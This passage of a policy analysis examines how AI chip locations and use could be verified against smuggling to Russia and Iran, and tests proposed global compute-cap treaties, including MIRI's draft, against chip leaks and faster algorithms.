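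Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat a location check. An owner can hide a chip's position by sending its replies on a detour, but then cannot prove that the chip is where it should be. Private high-speed fibre can make a chip look closer than it is if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of the physical limit. Someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify the timings, and a smuggler who copied a chip's key could have a nearby computer reply in its place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a specific site and placing many servers near high-risk countries.

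Signal timing costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. If the network covered a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found that signal timing was the cheapest option under discussion in Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

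Signal timing could work on some chips already sold, since engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100. But the owner has to install the update and keep the chip connected. The method can't track a shipment because a chip in a box can't respond to a signal, so BIS would have noticed nothing unusual about the Mumbai servers while they were in transit. If there were a register and each new chip had to report within, say, 60 days of delivery, the servers that left India in April 2024 would have been overdue before the last ones left in August.

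### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, can report a chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that it was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

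Even if all 100,000 were GB300s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply in 2026 alone. The announcement doesn't mention universities, government agencies or companies that buy chips for their own use.

The software is a small program on each server that reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It runs on Nvidia's last three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It therefore offers weaker proof for H100s, which make up most of the diverted chips in the known Russian case.

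Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* describes the location as approximate. Avellar and Grunewald cite earlier reports that Nvidia was developing a method based on signal delays. However, TecnoAndroid notes that the company has not said how it will establish location during BIS audits or when the requirement will start. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has announced no penalties. Until Nvidia provides these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the software could distinguish Abu Dhabi from Bandar Abbas, or what would happen to a customer who switched it off.

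### Finding out who uses a chip

A server that passes a location check in Almaty may still be doing work for a bank in Moscow. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters automatically search company registers for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies. They rate this as moderately effective before a sale, but it can't reveal what the buyer does later. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's stated use with its normal business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing power a cloud provider has given each customer.

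Cloud providers already have much of the evidence, because they bill customers by chip type and hours. Ansari counts these records among the mechanisms that are ready to use, but each provider sees only its own customers. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The software can identify the kind of job but not who ordered it, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

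### Hardware that meters or limits use

A meter inside the chip could record how many operations it had performed, and a built-in limit could stop the chip when it reached a set total. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each block needs a valid licence to keep part of the circuitry running. Ansari reports that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

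Another design puts a separate security processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The processor would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the whole system would fail if someone broke into it. Its effect on the chip's speed is unknown. A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain, which might work on chips already sold. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

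Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. Built-in enforcement and cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer prove how it had trained a model, are also among the least mature mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the hardware. If work began in early 2027, enough chips would have it sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035, by which time Russia's present chips would be obsolete.

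A state with good laboratories could probably defeat any such device eventually. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A broken seal is useful only if an inspector can see it, so such hardware suits an agreement between states better than an embargo.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

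The act is more flexible than the tracking requirement that press reports often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that companies could count some existing security practices toward compliance and that the department could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little since.

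Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give owners time to prepare. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the quoted text wouldn't stop the department from requiring surprise visits. The text also applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers, so it seems not to cover chips that stay where they were before the rule, which include most of Russia's stock.

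### Which checks survive in each setting

| Check | Licensed Gulf data centre | Transit state such as Kazakhstan | Russia or Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper records | Yes | Partly, until the first unreported resale | Only foreign sellers' records |
| Site visits and video | Yes | Only if the owner and government agree | No |
| Returned chips | Yes | Weak where the border with Russia is open | No |
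| Power and satellites | Yes, including the site's own meters | Satellites, and meters if the owner shares them | Satellites, for large sites only |
| Signal timing | Yes, with a server nearby | Yes, while the owner cooperates | No |
| On-chip metering | Not ready | Not ready | Not ready, and nobody could inspect it |

A Gulf company has reason to accept inspection because it will want newer chips in a few years. BIS could run signal checks continuously, use video when something looked wrong, and visit only when it had serious doubts, the order Avellar and Grunewald recommend. The unpublished terms of the Gulf agreements may already include some of these checks. War would set off false alarms because a landmark server can't distinguish a chip that has lost power from one that has left the country.

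Checking chips in Kazakhstan by signal timing doesn't require an American officer to enter the building. The owner only has to keep the chips connected, and Nvidia can refuse the next order if they stop responding. Freedom Holding would lose a lot if that happened, but a reseller that plans to close after one large deal would lose little, so the exporter still has to check the buyer before the sale.

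No check that needs the owner's help can work in Russia or Iran. An operator in Moscow can block the landmark server or run the chips on a closed network. If the chips stopped responding, BIS would know that they had left their approved site and who had them last, which could help stop the next shipment. But it wouldn't know where they went. Verification could therefore slow the growth of Russia's stock without making the estimate of its current size much more precise.

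### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. However, Nvidia has made location software compulsory for foreign customers, which makes it hard to call location checks infeasible.

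The security objection is stronger. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers". This is a good argument against remote shutdown, but the act would only locate chips, and Fleet Intelligence only reads data. Even so, a service that receives reports from data centres around the world is an attractive target, and an Emirati ministry may not want an American company to know how heavily it uses its chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Anyone who controlled the licences, or stole the means to issue them, could then shut down a customer's data centre.

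Foreign buyers might also lose trust in American suppliers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that the November export rule imposed more compliance work on honest customers who had already been vetted, and that it risked "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is only one salesman's view, but his reasoning probably applies in the Gulf too, where buyers have already accepted much more intrusive terms than a location check.

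A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that stricter rules would drive customers to Chinese chips. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

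But those chips went to Chinese customers, and for the next few years Huawei will have few to spare for a Gulf company that rejects Nvidia's location checks. The satellite precedent will become more relevant if Huawei begins to export chips in large numbers. It matters least for Russia and Iran, which can't lawfully buy Nvidia's chips with or without location checks.

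## Testing a global cap on computing power against these gaps

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that a state, a data centre or a single training run may use. Its supporters want to stop anyone from building AI systems too powerful to control, so a cap has to work in states that never sign it. Export controls can do some good even when they leak, but a single large leak could defeat a cap.

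*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower limits than existing laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't forbid the training.

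### What the main proposals would limit

The "Compute Pause Button" is a plan to halt training runs above a set size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes doing this with chips that have built-in limits, tracking of chips and their users, and controls on exports and production. According to the paper, the plan fails if any of the three is missing. The built-in limits are still years away.

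The proposal calls for experts to revise the limit regularly, and cites examples from other proposals of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster at that limit would have about 101,000 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, would pass 10^25 FLOP in three days. The cluster limit would therefore barely slow anyone down, and the plan would depend on the limit for training runs, which is harder to check from outside.

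Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would control who gets chips. An international agency would certify national AI regulators, and only states with a certified regulator could import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a register of chip serial numbers and add random audits and hardware features later. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would trigger extra scrutiny, and Belfield expects it to rise. He suggests that the United States and its allies could train leading models together. The plan therefore sets no fixed ceiling on members' computing power, while non-members would get no advanced chips.

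The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a full draft treaty. Its main limits are:

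- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP;
- advance approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors in the building;
- monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

Members would have 120 days to list their clusters and move them to declared sites. They would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies could keep running existing models. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these advances would undo the other limits.

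### Checking the draft treaty's figures

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The arithmetic is right for 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call optimistic. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the times are 18 days and five years. The draft correctly gives 15,824 as both the TPP of one H100 and the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations a second. The figures match because the first multiplies one chip's speed, 989 trillion operations a second, by 16 bits, and the second multiplies it by 16 chips.

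The limit on further training has a gap, however. On the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore download a large model and secretly retrain it beyond the limit. The paper compares the cluster size with the other two FLOP limits but not with this one.

The cluster limit also counts memory as well as speed, so fewer than 16 newer chips can exceed it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and five B300s, with up to 288 gigabytes each, have more. A server with eight B300s would therefore have to be monitored, even though one with eight H100s could stay unmonitored.

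Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below what near-leading models used in August 2025, citing DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. It is a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. They deliberately set the figure low to leave a margin for better algorithms and for their own uncertainty about which models are dangerous.

### A leakage test

The following steps show whether a cap can survive the leaks that exist already:

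1. Take the cap's limit on a single training run.
2. Estimate how many H100-equivalents a non-member could own or rent without members noticing.
3. Calculate the largest training run those chips allow in 90 days.
4. Compare it with the limit.
5. Repeat for later years, allowing for more efficient algorithms.

At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so 325 of them could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The table applies the test to two hypothetical cases. The first is an embargoed state with 3,000 hidden H100s in a single cluster, which equals the low estimate for Russia's stock and the high estimate for Iran's. The second is a Gulf state that leaves the agreement with 300,000 licensed H100-equivalents, about what Qatar would have if it bought H200s up to its ceiling.

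| Limit on a training run | Time with 3,000 H100s | Time with 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI, approval needed) | 2.3 hours | 84 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI, ban) | 10 days | 2.3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (example in the pause-button paper) | 98 days | 23 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (Belfield, extra scrutiny) | 2.7 years | 10 days |

The embargoed state can break MIRI's ban in under two weeks, but would need almost three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A low cap leaves a wider safety margin, but a state can easily break it with a small number of leaked chips. Raising the cap makes this harder, but allows everyone to train much stronger models.

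A company could also exceed the lower cap with rented chips. A Russian company renting 757 H100s, just below the American rental limit, would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. To support MIRI's ban, a rental rule would have to limit each customer's total use across all providers to about 700,000 H100-hours per training run. That would require a shared register, which does not exist today.

### How better algorithms change the result

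Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper from August, cites estimates from three to 60. The next table shows how many H100s could match the result of a 2026 run of 10^24 FLOP, again in 90 days.

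| Efficiency gain per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 325 | 163 | 81 | 41 |
| 3 times | 325 | 108 | 36 | 12 |
| 6 times | 325 | 54 | 9 | 2 |
| 60 times | 325 | 5 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

To keep banning the same models, the cap would have to fall as fast as the computing power needed to train them. If that fell threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to shrink to about 4 × 10^22 by 2029, and a developer could exceed it with 12 chips. The clusters that MIRI would leave unmonitored would then be large enough to break the limit. If it fell 60-fold each year, the cap would fail by 2028 unless governments could monitor individual chips.

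For planning several years ahead, it is better to assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year than 60-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over ten years, an average of 2.7-fold a year. At 60-fold a year, it would improve 216,000-fold in three years. But progress is uneven, and a government that plans for the average could be unprepared for a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

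Small runs seem to benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that at 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold. This is more reassuring about hobbyists than about a hidden cluster, because even 12 H100s do about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, millions of times more than the small runs in that comparison.

All these rates come from a period when thousands of researchers were publishing their results and testing ideas on ever larger clusters. If the treaty's members stopped that work, an embargoed state would have to continue it with 3,000 chips and whatever specialists it had left, and its progress would probably be far slower than threefold a year. MIRI's cap therefore depends as much on the research ban as on counting chips, but the ban is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and tracking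 where they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number for countries that cooperate, but interviews in Russia would require the government to let foreign officials question its scientists.

Someone would also have to decide how quickly to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adjusting it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) could help measure this, because it uses 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its estimate of efficiency gains is higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. But this kind of measurement requires a model that outsiders can test and an honest report of the computing power used to train it, and a secret laboratory would provide neither.

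### Hidden chips and licensed chips compared

In 90 days, the embargoed state could do 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a little less than half of GPT-4's training. The Gulf state could do 9.2 × 10^26, enough to train GPT-4 46 times, so its breach is a hundred times larger. The two largest American sites have an average of 1.06 million H100-equivalents, and a site of that size could do about 3.3 × 10^27. The table shows how long algorithms would have to improve, if a cap stopped work at those American sites, before each state could match in 90 days what one such site could have done in the same time in 2026.

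| Efficiency gain per year | 3,000 hidden H100s | 300,000 licensed H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.3 years | 8 months |
| 60 times | 1.4 years | 4 months |

The Gulf state could match the American run without better algorithms by training for 318 days instead of 90, while the embargoed state would need to train for 87 years.

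Members would notice the Gulf state's breach almost at once, because they would know where the data centre is and would see if the state expelled the inspectors or switched off the cameras. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 3,000 H100s uses roughly 6 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory, so it could stay hidden for months or years. The best chance of finding it would be through smugglers' records or an informant.

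Early warning is useful only if governments can act before a prohibited training run is finished. Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. In that time, 300,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50 times the limit and two and a half times the computation used to train GPT-4.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its monitored clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to build a forbidden model would be unlikely to follow that procedure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. For a state with 300,000 chips, the stronger safeguards they mention but leave out of the draft would matter far more than a notice period. These include remote kill switches, chips that stop working unless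 several governments renew their licences, and moving key data centres to third countries.

A quick breach would also face practical obstacles. The treaty's technical body could limit the connections between chips so that a site could run models but not train large ones, and replacing the networking equipment would take time. American companies are due to operate many of the Gulf's chips, and their engineers would presumably leave if a Gulf state broke the treaty.

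Large clusters need those engineers. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 300,000 would be interrupted about every ten minutes, and a cluster of 3,000 once or twice a day.

Refusing spare parts would wear down either stock only slowly. In the study of 1,056 chips mentioned earlier, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. Faulty processors or memory caused 220 of Meta's interruptions. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, but many probably didn't. At these rates, an owner without replacements would still have between about 1,900 and 2,900 of its 3,000 H100s after five years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, 1,900 chips would then achieve about 150 times as much as all 3,000 do today.

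MIRI's draft would also weaken the threat of withholding newer chips, because it bans research into better ones. The hardware of a state that left would age, but nobody else would have anything much faster.

### Bringing non-members in

Proposals for a global cap usually offer countries chips in return for accepting inspection. MIRI's draft would by default approve sales of AI chips between members and deny sales to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or newer process, which includes the main processors in most phones and laptops. These restrictions would be a severe penalty for India or Kazakhstan if they stayed out. Russia already faces similar restrictions, so it would have little more to lose.

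The UAE has accepted a bargain like this before. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation, and it now has four power reactors. Saudi Arabia long resisted the same terms. The chip deals with G42 and Humain also grant access in return for conditions.

But the chip deals are only a partial precedent for a cap. BIS alone monitors them, and their published terms cover who may use the chips rather than how large a model anyone may train. The United States could easily add a requirement to report training runs above an agreed size, because data-centre operators already have the billing records.

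Russia would be much harder to bring in, because Western governments would have to offer chips to a country whose weapons factories they are trying to cut off from electronics. Rented computing time might be easier to offer. Scher and colleagues note that their draft doesn't stop non-members from remotely using chips in member states, since inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. A Russian company could then train a small model in Kazakhstan, and Russia would have no servers to keep if the arrangement broke down.

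If offers failed, members could turn to secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with the target. As the Indian case showed, these work better on banks than on short-lived trading companies. MIRI's draft also suggests appealing to the UN Security Council, where Russia could veto any action against itself.

As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes, even against states that never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, but those states would surely dispute that. The United States and China would be reckless to bomb a nuclear-armed Russia over 3,000 chips. A threat against a Gulf data centre would be more believable, especially since Iranian drones have shown how exposed such sites are.

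Limiting factory production would restrict the supply of chips to everyone, including states that refuse to sign. The draft lets its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes most AI chips on a process that probably only two or three plants can run, so inspectors would have few places to visit. They suggest Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

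A production cap would make it much harder for any state to collect another 300,000 chips, but it would do little to stop small leaks. If governments cut Nvidia's expected 2026 supply of 23 million H100-equivalents by 90%, smugglers could still obtain 3,000 by diverting about 0.13% of the remainder. The cap would also have to cover Huawei, which makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. China would have to accept being that far behind, perhaps permanently, since the draft restricts research into better chips and gives Washington a veto over transfers of chipmaking equipment.

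### What Russia, China and the Gulf states want

China supports international rules for AI but objects to those that restrict access to technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Beijing would probably dismiss a cap run by the supplier coalition as another export control. It might be more interested in MIRI's draft, which gives China the same veto as the United States. Belfield notes that a draft of China's AI law used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so the basic method is familiar to Chinese lawyers.

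Russia has shown less interest in binding limits. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. A treaty that put American inspectors in Sberbank's data centres would also conflict with Putin's goal of "sovereign" AI. If the closer cooperation on AI that he and Xi Jinping promised in their May 2026 declaration comes to include Huawei chips, anyone enforcing a cap would have more hardware to find.

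China's relationship with Russia could weaken MIRI's treaty even if both countries signed it. The draft requires every member of the governing council to approve a surprise inspection, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China. China could therefore block a surprise inspection in Russia, and the United States could block one in Israel.

The Gulf states have kept ties with both sides. The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, as did China and the United States. The UAE also belongs to BRICS, alongside Russia, China and Iran. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with more access for developing countries. No Gulf government appears to have publicly backed a cap, and they have invested billions of dollars in expanding computing power. They might still accept a cap if it guaranteed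 them chips, because most of their planned data centres could earn money by running existing models.

### Whether a cap could hold

Optimists can point out that the known leaks are far too small to support leading AI development. The embargoed state's 3,000 chips amount to about 1/350 of one of the largest American sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the largest training runs grow about fivefold each year. If that growth continued for three years, the 3,000 chips would provide about 1/44,000 of the computing power needed for a leading model.

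But that calculation applies to a world without a cap. Once everyone else stops scaling up, the hidden laboratory no longer has to keep up with them. Scher and colleagues therefore look at the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total, which is the right measure for a cap.

The optimists' better argument is that the embargoed state couldn't build anything close to the leading models of 2026 today. A run of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's treaty, but it is only about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. Suppose dangerous models need at least 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. At a threefold annual gain, the embargoed state couldn't train one in 90 days until about two years from now. At a sixtyfold annual gain, it could do so seven months from now. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs,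 so governments can't tell how much of that time they can safely use.

Barnett argues that governments are losing the ability to impose a cap, because chips are spreading through smuggling and lawful sales and researchers keep publishing better ways to train one model across many small sites. He considers it difficult to recover chips once they have spread and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress, whereas a government that refuses inspection could later accept it. Chinese supply would add to the problem, since even 1% of Huawei's 2026 output would nearly quadruple the embargoed state's 3,000 H100-equivalents.

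Barnett's most serious warning is that an embargoed state that stole a dangerous model could run it on one or two servers, since the weights of even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Every realistic estimate of leakage is higher than that, so a training cap can help only if governments impose it before anyone trains such a model. Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. He recommends starting with cheaper steps that keep a cap possible, such as tracking chips and selling small customers cloud access instead of hardware.

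Fixing the number of chips might not stop progress either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens if AI systems do more and more AI research while the supply of chips and human researchers stays the same. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mainly on how quickly efficiency improves. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, which a cap would restrict, so the danger under a cap is probably lower than in the simulations. The results are still a good reason to monitor what existing models are doing as well as what companies are training.

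The last objection is that a cap run by the suppliers would be unjust. The NPT divides the world into states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield's plan could create a similar division, because the United States and its allies could keep training leading models while they inspected everyone else. MIRI's draft is fairer in one way, since its ban applies to American and Chinese companies too. But those companies could keep running the powerful models they had trained before the treaty, and other countries could rent those models but never build equally powerful ones.

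Supporters can reply that losing control of a superintelligent system would harm every country, including those with no AI industry, and that a treaty among 190 equal members might take decades to negotiate, as the nuclear regime did. These arguments may justify giving the two leading powers, the United States and China, a large role at the start, but they don't justify all the authority that MIRI's draft gives them. The two countries could amend the treaty by themselves and bind every other member, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. A Gulf or Central Asian government that joined MIRI's treaty could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but it would have no vote on the treaty's computing limit.
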